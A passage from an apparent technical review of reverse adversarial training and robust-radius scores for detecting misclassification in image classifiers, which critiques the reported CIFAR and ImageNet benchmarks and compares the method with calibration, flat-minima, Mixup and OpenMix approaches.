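|---|---|---|---|---|---|
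| ResNet110 | Standard, softmax confidence | 0.8462 | 55.76% | 76.65 | 76.79% |
| ResNet110 | RAT, radius (RR-BS) | 0.8635 | 43.75% | 67.73 | 76.40% |
| ResNet110 | RAT, softmax confidence | 0.8693 | 44.72% | 69.23 | 76.40% |
| ResNet110 | OpenMix | 0.8660 | 44.29% | 71.79 | 75.31% |
| WideResNet-28 | Standard, softmax confidence | 0.8665 | 52.35% | 50.40 | 82.44% |
| WideResNet-28 | RAT, radius (RR-BS) | 0.8928 | 34.30% | 39.10 | 82.14% |
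| WideResNet-28 | RAT, softmax confidence | 0.8935 | 36.11% | 41.11 | 82.14% |
| WideResNet-28 | OpenMix | 0.9018 | 36.16% | 34.39 | 83.32% |

RAT again improves on ordinary training, this time with accuracy 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower. But most of the improvement is available with softmax confidence. The radius has slightly better FPR95 and AURC than softmax confidence on the same RAT networks, and slightly worse AUROC.

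AURC and FPR95 depend heavily on the errors near the top of the ranking, so the radius may be better at exposing confident errors and worse at ranking doubtful predictions. That would fit Yan and Weng's finding that the radius loses less of its AUROC among high-confidence predictions. But the differences are small, and computing RR-BS takes 26 passes through the network.

On CIFAR-100, RAT with the radius has a lower AURC than OpenMix on the ResNet110, but OpenMix has a clearly lower AURC on the WideResNet. Part of OpenMix's advantage on the WideResNet comes from making fewer errors, since its accuracy is 1.2 percentage points higher. It also ranks its predictions better, with an AUROC 0.009 higher.

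### The radius loses on ImageNet

| Training and score | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, softmax confidence | 0.8644 | 45.95% | 69.69 | 76.20% |
| RAT, radius (RR-BS) | 0.8465 | 53.10% | 71.85 | 77.29% |
| RAT, softmax confidence | 0.8679 | 47.37% | 64.99 | 77.29% |
| OpenMix | 0.8674 | 45.38% | 65.53 | 76.98% |

On ImageNet, the RAT network's radius detects errors less well than the ordinary network's softmax confidence by all three measures. Its AURC is higher even though the RAT network is more accurate. To catch 95% of the errors in 10,000 images, a user ranking by the radius would flag about 4,100 correct predictions, compared with about 3,500 using the ordinary network's softmax confidence.

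Yan and Weng nonetheless write that their method consistently outperforms every confidence score on every combination of dataset and architecture. For ImageNet, this holds only for AUROC and AURC, and only if "our method" can also mean RAT with softmax confidence, which still has a worse FPR95 than the ordinary network. On their project page, they also state under the ImageNet results that RAT with the radius consistently outperforms the baselines, but their own figures contradict this.

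The improvement from RAT with softmax confidence may come from higher accuracy rather than better error detection. AUROC rose by only 0.0035. AURC fell by 6.7%, but AURC also depends on accuracy, and the error rate fell from 23.80% to 22.71%, a relative reduction of 4.6%. With a random ranking, AURC equals the error rate, so it would also have fallen by 4.6%. With a perfect ranking, it would have fallen by about 9%. The observed reduction lies between these values, so higher accuracy alone could account for it.

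The accuracy gain may in turn come from RAT's 80 extra passes through the data. To separate RAT's effect from that of the extra training, we would need to train the ordinary network for 80 more passes with Mixup but without the adversarial term. Yan and Weng don't report such a network.

Across the five RAT networks, the radius's advantage over softmax confidence in AUROC goes steadily from positive to negative:

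| RAT network | AUROC of the radius minus AUROC of softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | +0.021 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | +0.007 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | −0.001 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | −0.006 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | −0.021 |

The number of classes rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 down the table, which suggests an explanation. With 1,000 classes, the single direction that RR-BS searches may often miss the nearest boundary, which would make the estimated radius too large by different amounts for different images. A stronger search should reduce this problem, but Yan and Weng report results with PGD, FAB and DeepFool only for CIFAR-10.

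The other explanation is that even the exact radius would rank ImageNet predictions badly. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, which differ in fine detail. Correct predictions for such classes may have small radii, like those for the narrow pair of classes in the theory section. In that case a better search wouldn't help. With only five networks, which also differ in accuracy, image size and training, we can't tell which explanation is right.

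RAT raised the AUROC of softmax confidence by 0.0035 on ImageNet, compared with 0.017 and 0.039 on CIFAR-10. If the reverse branch were responsible for the gains, RAT should have helped more on ImageNet, as the previous section explained. The smaller gain is only weak evidence against that explanation, because RAT trained the CIFAR-10 networks from scratch for 500 passes and had far less time to change the ImageNet network.

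### Most of the gain doesn't need separate treatment of errors

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. Yan and Weng ran one on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, comparing RAT with standard, adversarial and reverse adversarial training. They used the RR-BS radius as the score. The last column of the table has the earlier ResNet-18 results, which they used to motivate RAT.

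| Training | AUROC, WideResNet-28 | AURC × 1,000, WideResNet-28 | AUROC, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9261 ± 0.0053 | 4.08 ± 0.27 | 0.8293 |
| Adversarial | 0.9548 ± 0.0069 | 1.88 ± 0.48 | 0.8249 |
| Reverse adversarial | 0.9503 ± 0.0077 | 2.54 ± 0.61 | 0.8246 |
| RAT | 0.9585 ± 0.0034 | 1.60 ± 0.19 | not reported |

RAT has the best averages on the WideResNet, but adversarial training alone achieves 89% of RAT's gain over standard training in both AUROC and AURC. RAT's separate treatment of wrong predictions accounts for the rest, an improvement of 0.0037 in AUROC and 0.28 in AURC. Both differences are smaller than the spread of the adversarial training results.

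This doesn't prove that separate treatment is useless. If Yan and Weng used the same three splits for every method, RAT may have beaten adversarial training by a similar amount on each split. Comparing the methods on each split would then be more convincing than comparing their averages, but Yan and Weng don't report those results. The ablation also covers only CIFAR-10, where the reverse branch may rarely apply.

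The ablation also conflicts with the argument for RAT. Yan and Weng chose to treat right and wrong predictions differently because adversarial training enlarged the ResNet-18's median radii without improving AUROC. On the WideResNet, however, treating both alike raised AUROC by 0.029.

They don't explain the discrepancy or name the dataset they used for the ResNet-18. The network's AUROC of 0.83 is much lower than any CIFAR-10 result for the radius, so the dataset may have been harder. Adversarial training might then improve error detection on CIFAR-10 but not on harder data, which would fit the weak results on ImageNet. The training recipe may also have differed, for example in its use of Mixup.

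Yan and Weng give median radii for the other three kinds of training but not for RAT, so neither experiment shows whether RAT moves the two groups' radii in opposite directions as intended. The radius ranks predictions better after RAT, but that could happen even if every radius had grown.

### Why opposite methods both help

The most puzzling result in the ablation is that reverse adversarial training also works. In the linear example of the previous section, the adversarial branch favoured gentle gradients and the reverse branch steep ones. The same holds approximately for a deep network when the attack budget ε is small. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If the ablation added the ordinary loss in every case, as RAT does, the networks minimised approximately

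$$2\ell + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 \quad \text{(adversarial)}, \qquad 2\ell - \varepsilon\|g\|_1 \quad \text{(reverse adversarial)}.$$

Reverse adversarial training raised AUROC by 0.024, only slightly less than adversarial training did. If gentler gradients caused the better ranking, we would expect reverse adversarial training to make the ranking worse.

The approximation is rough, because the budget of 0.001 is larger than many radii in an ordinary network, and the gradient can change considerably over that distance. The two terms could also improve the ranking in different ways. But the simplest explanation is that the methods share something that standard training lacks.

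The doubled loss is one such thing, although doubling a loss mainly makes the training steps larger. Mixup is a more likely candidate. Yan and Weng trained all the RAT networks with it and presumably kept it for the adversarial and reverse adversarial networks in the ablation. They don't specify whether they also used it for the standard network.

Their results for Mixup alone show how much this could matter. The table compares AUROC for standard training, Mixup and RAT, using softmax confidence for RAT and presumably for Mixup too.

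| Dataset and network | Standard | Mixup | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.8980 | 0.9341 | 0.9373 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 0.9238 | 0.8987 | 0.9412 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.8665 | 0.8841 | 0.8935 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 0.8462 | 0.8479 | 0.8693 |

On the WideResNet, Mixup alone achieved 92% of RAT's gain on CIFAR-10 and 65% on CIFAR-100. The ablation used this network and CIFAR-10, the combination on which Mixup helps most. On the ResNet110, Mixup made detection worse on CIFAR-10 and barely changed it on CIFAR-100, but RAT improved detection on both datasets, so Mixup alone can't explain RAT's results on that network.

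We can't subtract the effect of Mixup from that of RAT, because other parts of the training probably differed. On CIFAR-10, the RAT networks are 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the Mixup networks, even though both use Mixup. The additional loss term might explain this, but so might RAT's 500 passes through the data. A clean test would train each of the four networks in the ablation twice, with and without Mixup, and keep the rest of the training the same.

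If the standard network in the ablation used Mixup, most of the gain comes from adversarial training; otherwise, much of it may come from Mixup. Either way, most of the gain does not come from the rule that distinguishes RAT from adversarial training.

### How reliable the differences are

In the table captions, Yan and Weng call the three random splits of the test data "independent runs", but they don't mention training any network more than once. The spreads therefore probably don't include the variation between training runs. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights make somewhat different errors, and their AUROCs would differ too.

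Because the splits overlap so much, they also understate the uncertainty from the choice of test images. By standard approximations, an AUROC of 0.96 measured on the WideResNet's roughly 190 CIFAR-10 errors has a standard error of about 0.006 to 0.010, depending on how the scores are distributed. The difference of 0.0037 between RAT and adversarial training is too small to interpret on such a sample. The choice of test images is unlikely to explain the larger gain of 0.029 from adversarial training.

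FPR95 is the least reliable of the three measures on CIFAR-10. To catch 95% of about 190 errors, the threshold can miss only nine, so it depends on roughly the ten most confident errors. Adding a few such errors to the test set, or removing them, can change FPR95 drastically. On the WideResNet, RAT with softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 33.76% with a standard deviation of 19.56 percentage points. On the ResNet110, ODIN had an FPR95 of 54.05% with a standard deviation of 39.83 points.

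The headline comparison is more reliable. The ResNet110 makes about 290 errors after ordinary training and 350 after RAT, and the standard deviations of its FPR95 are 8.76 and 1.74 points, respectively. The 21.62-point difference in FPR95 is large relative to these, and AUROC and AURC also improved. RAT's advantage on this network is therefore probably real, but 21.62 points is an imprecise estimate of it.

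The larger datasets give more precise results because their test splits contain more errors, which leaves less room for chance in the choice of images. The CIFAR-100 splits contain about 1,400 to 1,900 errors, and the ImageNet splits contain more than 9,000. The radius does worst in the ImageNet comparison, the most precise one, where it trails the ordinary network's softmax confidence by 0.018 in AUROC, with standard deviations of about 0.0005.

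The small number of errors also affects the tuning. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet misclassifies about 50 of the 2,000 tuning images. Yan and Weng used these images to choose among 15 temperatures for the radius, 12 image shifts for softmax confidence, and all 180 combinations of the two for ODIN and DOCTOR. With so few errors, the combination that looks best on the tuning images may do poorly on the rest. This puts scores with more settings at a disadvantage, which supports Yan and Weng's argument that a score with one setting is easier to use. The comparison may also underestimate how well ODIN and DOCTOR would do with more tuning data.

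RelU learned its uncertainty estimator from even less data, half of the tuning images. On CIFAR-10 that is 1,000 images, of which the WideResNet misclassified about 25. RelU had the worst AUROC of all the scores on every network, but this is weak evidence of how it would do with a larger training set.

Yan and Weng report results only for an attack budget of 0.001, so we don't know whether RAT needs careful tuning of this setting or whether a different budget would have helped on ImageNet. Changing the budget requires a full training run, unlike changing the temperature of the radius.

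The reported experiments also include no measure of calibration. The radius isn't a probability, so a user would have to fit a conversion on labelled images to learn how likely a prediction with a radius of 0.002 is to be right. Softmax confidence is already on a probability scale, but RAT may have made it match actual accuracy better or worse. A calibration measurement would have been useful because RAT with softmax confidence is the better option on ImageNet.

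### Corrupted images

A classifier in use often receives worse images than those in its test set. Yan and Weng therefore also tested error detection on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with 15 common kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. They tuned each score on clean images, then measured AUROC and FPR95 on corrupted versions of the remaining images. This tuning is realistic because users rarely know which corruption to expect.

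They conclude that their method outperformed the baselines on every kind of corruption, but they present the results only as a plot, without the numbers, and it covers neither accuracy nor AURC. Two networks can differ much more in accuracy on noisy images than on clean ones, so they may make very different errors. One network could then have a higher AUROC because its errors are more numerous and easier to detect. Training on slightly changed images might also make a network more resistant to noise, in which case the advantage could come from the training and not the radius.

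FPR95 also overstates how well the method would work in practice. It uses the threshold that catches 95% of the errors on the corrupted images, and finding that threshold requires their true labels. Without those labels, a user would have to keep a threshold chosen on clean images. If noise moves many images closer to the boundary, that threshold may flag most of them, even if errors still tend to have smaller radii than correct predictions.

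### Publication, code and replication

Yan and Weng released the paper as a preprint on 18 March 2025. By July 2025 they hadn't posted a revision, and the preprint's record listed no journal or conference. Their project page also cites only the preprint. There is no sign that the paper has passed peer review, which might have caught the miscalculated AURC reduction and the claim about ImageNet.

They promised to release their code in a repository called RAT_MisD on the Trustworthy ML Lab's GitHub account. The account's front page didn't list it in April 2026, but that page showed only some of the account's repositories. The code would settle several open questions, including how RAT decides whether a prediction on a blended image is correct and whether the standard network in the ablation had Mixup.

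No other group appears to have published a replication. Kalita and Singh tested related scores in October 2026, but they excluded methods that change how a network is trained. All the benchmark results for RAT therefore come from Yan and Weng's own networks.

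## Comparison with ordinary adversarial training and calibration methods

In Yan and Weng's CIFAR-10 ablation, adversarial training without RAT's special rule for errors achieved most of RAT's improvement. A user might therefore do as well with an older method, such as standard adversarial training, calibration, or one of several ways of altering the images or weights during training. Other groups have tested these methods on many networks, but not alongside RAT.

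### Adversarial training at its usual budget

Adversarial training on CIFAR images usually uses a budget of 8/255, far larger than RAT's. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared seven adversarial training methods as error detectors. They used two architectures, two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and four kinds of data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), and kept the rest of the training as similar as they could. They trained every network three times from different random seeds, so their standard deviations include the variation between training runs, which Yan and Weng's probably leave out.

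The simplest method, AT, trains only on attacked images. TRADES trains on unchanged images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) can be added to either, and trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. IKL-AT and TRADES-EMFF are newer methods related to TRADES. The seventh method, EV-AT, is Sournac and colleagues' own.

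Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, which Traub and colleagues proposed as a replacement for AURC. AUGRC averages the number of accepted errors as a share of all predictions instead of only the accepted ones, so a single very confident error can't dominate it. For a classifier with accuracy a,

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{(1-a)^2}{2} + a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

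The first term is the value a perfect ranking would give, and the second is the penalty for ranking wrong predictions above correct ones. Lower values are better. The table shows results for a WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with the simplest augmentation. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Method | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, attacked | AUGRC × 100, unchanged | AUGRC × 100, attacked |
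|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 2.79 | 12.32 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.851 | 0.966 | 2.96 | 11.64 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 3.83 | 12.82 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.810 | 0.939 | 3.58 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 3.48 | 11.27 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 0.801 | 0.932 | 3.67 | 14.03 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.857 | 0.970 | 2.20 | 10.70 |

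Sournac and colleagues conclude that several methods raise accuracy under attack but rank uncertain predictions worse. The AUROC columns support this. IKL-AT correctly classifies about 4.5 percentage points more of the attacked images than AT, but its AUROC is lower on both attacked images (0.932 against 0.975) and unchanged ones (0.814 against 0.868).

The example they give is a poor one, though. They describe IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP as weak in AUGRC under attack, but these two have the best AUGRC of the six older methods. AUGRC mostly measures accuracy when a network gets almost half of the images wrong. Under attack, AT has an accuracy term of 11.70 and a ranking penalty of 0.63 in the AUGRC formula. IKL-AT has a larger penalty, 1.67, but its accuracy term is only 9.60, so its total is lower.

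The results on unchanged images matter more for a comparison with RAT, because RAT isn't a defence against attacks of this size. The six older methods all classify about 85% of these images correctly, so accuracy explains little of the difference in AUROC. AT and AT-AWP detect errors clearly better than the four methods that penalise changes in the output. This fits the earlier argument that such penalties, like MART's, can make errors robust. But EV-AT also has such a penalty, and its AUROC is 0.857, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

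### What EV-AT adds

In Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the class probabilities themselves are. With evidence of 8, 1 and 0 for three classes, α is (9, 2, 1). Dividing by the total of 12 gives probabilities of 75%, 17% and 8%. With α = (90, 20, 10), the probabilities would be the same but less uncertain, because the total would be ten times larger.

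Training rewards evidence for the true class on unchanged images and penalises changes in log α when an image is attacked. This limits changes in both the probabilities and the sum of the α values. If no log α changes by more than 0.1, the sum changes by at most 11% and each probability by at most 22%.

With this architecture on CIFAR-10, EV-AT had the best AUGRC, averaged over unchanged and attacked images, for each of the four augmentations. Its advantage over AT comes mainly from accuracy. AT ranks predictions better than EV-AT with three of the four augmentations, as measured by AUROC averaged in the same way. On CIFAR-100 with the simplest augmentation, IKL-AT beat EV-AT in both average accuracy and average AUGRC.

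For a classifier that nobody attacks, a variant that Sournac and colleagues rejected looks better than their final method. The variant penalises changes in the class probabilities instead of log α. Accuracy under attack fell from 56% to 38%, which made it one of the worst variants by their averages. But on unchanged images, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.7%, and error detection improved considerably, with AUROC rising from 0.836 to 0.884 and AUGRC × 100 falling from 2.73 to 1.23. RAT's tiny budget similarly trades robustness for better error detection.

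The experiments included no ordinarily trained network, so they can't show whether adversarial training at 8/255 helps error detection. A rough comparison suggests that it hurts. On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, AURC × 1,000 was 34 for AT and 28 for EV-AT, compared with 4.4 for Yan and Weng's ordinary WideResNet-28. The networks and training recipes differ, but much of the gap must come from accuracy, since AT made about six times as many errors as the ordinary network.

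### Less overconfident, but no better at ranking

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with an ordinary counterpart they trained for each architecture. They measured overconfidence as the average softmax confidence of wrong predictions. The robust networks were consistently less overconfident, even on unchanged images.

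Robust networks were no better than ordinary ones at detecting errors on unchanged images. On CIFAR, the two performed very similarly on average, and on ImageNet, where only a few robust networks were available, the ordinary network did best. The robust networks had a clear advantage under PGD attacks, which made the ordinary networks more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

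These findings are compatible because overconfidence is an average over the errors alone, while AUROC compares errors with correct predictions. Take an invented example with four predictions from each network:

| Network | Confidence of three correct predictions | Confidence of one wrong prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Robust | 0.80, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

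The ordinary network is badly overconfident in its error, but a confidence threshold of 0.965 rejects only that error. The robust network is much less confident in its error, but it is even less confident in two of its correct predictions, so any threshold that rejects the error also rejects them. If adversarial training lowers confidence on all predictions, it reduces overconfidence whether or not it gets better at ranking correct predictions above errors.

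Grabinski and colleagues also report an average expected calibration error of 0.67 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. The 0.67 looks too high to be the usual measure. A network that classifies 95% of images correctly and is overconfident at every level can't have an average gap between confidence and accuracy above 0.05, because its confidence can't exceed 1. They also note that adversarially trained networks aren't always better calibrated on unchanged images.

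### Why one temperature barely changes the ranking

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled held-out images. A T above 1 makes all predictions less confident.

With two classes, softmax confidence becomes $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$, where m is the logit margin, so a larger margin gives a higher confidence whatever T is. As the first section mentioned, the order can change with more classes. T then affects how much the more distant rivals count:

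| Image | Gaps to the two rival classes | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 10 | 88% | 73% |
| B | 3 and 3 | 91% | 69% |

Image B ranks above image A at T = 1 but below it at T = 2. Such a reversal requires two images with similar confidence but quite different sets of rival classes, so most pairs keep their order.

*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* measured how temperature scaling affects error detection. Choosing the temperature T on held-out images made detection slightly worse. Even the best T for the test images, which no user could know in advance, gave a negligible improvement.

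### Calibration methods that harm detection, and one kind of training that helps

Other methods improve calibration by changing the training, which can change the ranking a great deal. Label smoothing sets the target for the true class slightly below 100%. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with high confidence. Mixup also tends to lower confidence.

Zhu and colleagues compared these with methods that search for flat minima, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes barely raise the loss. In the table, AUROC and AURC are for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10.

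| Training | Calibration error, ResNet110 | AUROC, ResNet110 | AURC × 1,000, ResNet110 | AUROC, WideResNet | AURC × 1,000, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 0.908 | 9.94 | 0.932 | 4.89 |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 | 10.70 | 0.919 | 6.91 |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 0.869 | 15.05 | 0.912 | 6.24 |
| Label smoothing | below 4.14% | 0.819 | 24.50 | 0.853 | 16.69 |
| SAM | 1.86% | 0.937 | 5.31 | 0.951 | 2.85 |
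| SWA | 1.33% | 0.937 | 6.38 | 0.953 | 2.84 |
| SAM and SWA | 0.50% | 0.938 | 5.57 | 0.954 | 2.60 |

Focal loss, Mixup and label smoothing all improved calibration on the ResNet110 but made error detection worse, and label smoothing made it much worse. Results on ImageNet were similar. The proposed explanation is that these methods lower the confidence of correct predictions as well as wrong ones. Label smoothing does little to reward a network for giving an easy image 99.9% confidence and a harder one 97%, so the network loses information about which images are hard. Average confidence moves closer to accuracy, but the confidences of correct and wrong predictions overlap more.

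Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) improved both calibration and ranking. SWA averages the weights the network passes through late in training. SAM resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the pixels. At each step, it finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then adjusts the network to lower the loss with those changed weights.

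Zhu and colleagues suggest that flat minima help because a prediction that stays correct when the weights change must have a large confidence margin. This is more a motivation than a proof, since wrong predictions could also stay the same when the weights change. But in their measurements, combining the two methods lowered the confidence of wrong predictions and largely preserved that of correct ones. It also raised the WideResNet's AUROC on corrupted images from 0.838 to 0.873.

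Yan and Weng didn't compare RAT with flat-minima training, although flat-minima training needs no extra data and its results are comparable. The next table gives each method's reduction in AURC relative to the ordinary network in its own study.

| Dataset and network | SAM and SWA, softmax confidence | RAT, softmax confidence | RAT, radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 44% | 26% | 29% |
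| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 47% | 47% | 64% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 26% | 10% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 21% | 18% | 22% |

These percentages don't show which method is better. The ordinary ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 had an AURC of 9.94 in the flat-minima study and 5.09 in the RAT study, so flat-minima training had more room for improvement there. AURC also improves when accuracy rises, as it did with flat-minima training. Still, comparing RAT with flat-minima training on the same networks would be a harder test than comparing it with Mixup or label smoothing.

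Zhu and colleagues found that late in ordinary training, the ResNet110's accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising while its AUROC fell. Two training methods can therefore differ in error detection simply because one trained for longer. Flat-minima training largely removed the late decline in AUROC.

The benefit doesn't clearly carry over to adversarial training. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also changes the weights to raise the loss. In the CIFAR-10 results of Sournac and colleagues, AWP lowered the AUROC on unchanged images from 0.868 to 0.851 for AT but raised it from 0.799 to 0.810 for TRADES.

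Like removing overconfidence, recognising inputs that belong to none of the known classes does not guarantee a good ranking of ordinary errors. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that many popular methods for this task, called out-of-distribution detection, hinder error detection, whether they change the training or only rescore the outputs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested such scores on networks that recognise actions in video. On one dataset, HMDB51, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.857 for the largest logit and 0.850 for the energy score, which combines all the logits.

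### Turning a radius into a probability

The radius isn't a probability, but we can convert it to one with labelled images that the network hasn't trained on.

One way is to fit a logistic curve to these images,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+br)}}.$$

This formula is exact, with a = 0, in the theory section's example with two Gaussian clouds. For a real network, we would estimate both constants from the held-out images. If the fit gave a = 0.5 and b = 2,000, radii of 0.0002, 0.001 and 0.002 would correspond to probabilities of 71%, 92% and 99%. The conversion preserves the order of the radii as long as b is positive, so it doesn't change AUROC.

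Another way is to sort the held-out images by radius, divide them into groups and use each group's accuracy. This assumes no particular curve, but it needs more data. Suppose we have 2,000 held-out images and the network gets 50 wrong. With ten groups of 200, the group with the largest radii may contain no errors. That would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, so we couldn't tell whether such predictions are right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

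Like a threshold on the radius, either conversion is valid only for the network and the kind of images we fitted it on. Even on those images, the probabilities are right only on average. In the example with a wide and a narrow pair of classes, predictions at a distance of 0.1 are right 55% of the time for the wide pair and 99% for the narrow one. If each pair accounted for half of the predictions at that distance, the conversion would give them all a probability of about 77%.

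### Mixup, RegMixup and OpenMix

Mixup is part of RAT's training recipe, but its effect on error detection varies between studies. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup raised AUROC considerably in Yan and Weng's experiments but lowered it in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues found that mixup barely changed the WideResNet's AUROC.

RegMixup is meant to avoid Mixup's side effects. It keeps the ordinary loss on unblended images and adds a second loss on images blended more evenly than in Mixup. The network can then learn to be confident about clear images and uncertain about images that fall between classes. The second loss roughly doubles the computation per training step.

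OpenMix blends each training image with an outlier, an image from outside the known classes, and adds an extra class for outliers. A blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier is labelled 70% "cat" and 30% extra class, so the network learns to lower its confidence gradually as an image becomes less typical. An older method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about whole outliers. Liu and colleagues explain that this also compresses the network's confidence on ordinary images, which makes its errors on them harder to detect.

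The drawback of OpenMix is that it needs extra data. In the comparison with RAT, its outlier set for CIFAR was six times as large as the training set. For medical scans or industrial parts, a suitable set of outliers may not exist.

Liu and colleagues report the most recent results for this family of methods, but their networks classify video clips using both the images and the motion between frames. All scores below are AUROCs for softmax confidence.

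| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 0.765 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| HAC | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.828 |
| Kinetics-600 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.861 |

Mixup and RegMixup improved the ranking only on EPIC-Kitchens. On HAC, Mixup worsened the ranking but still lowered AURC × 1,000 from 42.9 to 34.1, because accuracy rose from 82.1% to 84.4%.

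Adaptive Confidence Regularization makes outliers without extra data. It swaps some of the network's internal features between the image stream and the motion stream, and labels the result as partly the true class and partly an outlier class. The more features it swaps, the larger the outlier share. The training also penalises the network when its combined confidence is lower than that of either stream alone, which the paper reports is much more common among errors. The reported AURC is up to 9.6% lower than that of the best earlier method, in a comparison that included OpenMix. But both parts of the training need two streams of input, so they don't apply directly to a classifier of single photographs.

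### The trade-offs side by side

The last three columns compare each method with ordinary training and softmax confidence on unchanged images. A dash means none of the studies above gives a figure for that comparison.

| Method | Extra data | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Accuracy | Ranking of errors | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Small labelled set | Fitting one number | One forward pass | Unchanged | Almost unchanged | Better |
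| Adversarial training at 8/255 | None required | An attack at every step | One forward pass | Usually lower | Similar on CIFAR, worse on ImageNet | Less overconfident, but not always better calibrated |
| EV-AT | None | A third less than TRADES-AWP | One forward pass | — | — | — |
| Label smoothing or focal loss | None | About the same | One forward pass | About the same | Worse | Better |
| SAM and SWA | None | About double | One forward pass | Higher | Better | Better |
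| Mixup | None | About the same | One forward pass | Varies | Varies | Better on CIFAR-10 |
| RegMixup | None | About double | One forward pass | Same or higher on video | Varies on video | — |
| OpenMix | 300,000 to 1.8 million outlier images | About double | One forward pass | Lower in three of five tests | Better AUROC in four of five tests | — |
| RAT, softmax confidence | None | About double per step | One forward pass, or two and a backward pass with the tuned image shift | From 0.7 points lower to 1.1 points higher | Better AUROC in five of five tests | — |
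| RAT, radius | Small labelled set for the temperature | About double per step | One backward pass and 2 (RR-Fast) or 25 (RR-BS) forward passes | Same as the row above | Better on CIFAR, worse on ImageNet | — (the radius needs converting to a probability first) |

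## Tests by other groups: does instability add to softmax confidence?

Other groups have tested the idea behind RAT, that an easily changed prediction is more likely to be wrong. In the most direct test, Kalita and Singh scored predictions by how stable they are under six mild image operations. Their results are evidence about the general idea and not about RAT, because this stability is different from the robust radius and they did not train any network to make it more informative.

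### The stability score

Kalita and Singh apply the six operations from the theory section, such as slight rotation and blur, one at a time and run the network on each result. Their stability score is the average of two numbers: the share of operations that leave the predicted class unchanged (label stability) and one minus the average change in confidence. If one operation in six flips the prediction and confidence changes by 0.12 on average, the two numbers are 0.83 and 0.88, and the score is 0.86.

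They ran 201 evaluations, each on 1,000 images with one network, one dataset and one random seed. The datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10 (similar to CIFAR-10, but with larger photographs), photographs of scenery, and retinal scans.

They also committed to five predictions before running their experiments on attacked and unfamiliar images, including that stability would beat softmax confidence on attacked images and that no score of this kind would beat softmax confidence at detecting errors on clean images. They don't say whether they had already seen the clean-image results, so the prediction about attacked images was the more demanding one.

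### Clean images

The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors on clean images. In a frozen network, the internal layers keep their weights from ImageNet training, and only a new last layer learns the task.

| Networks | Evaluations | Softmax confidence | Logit margin | Stability score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
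| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Five last layers on shared features | 36 | 0.851 | — | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The stability score did worse than softmax confidence in every family and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. The deficit was 0.057 for the frozen convolutional networks (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). It was only 0.016 for the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, which are the most similar to Yan and Weng's, but the stability score still beat softmax confidence in just 3 of 42 evaluations.

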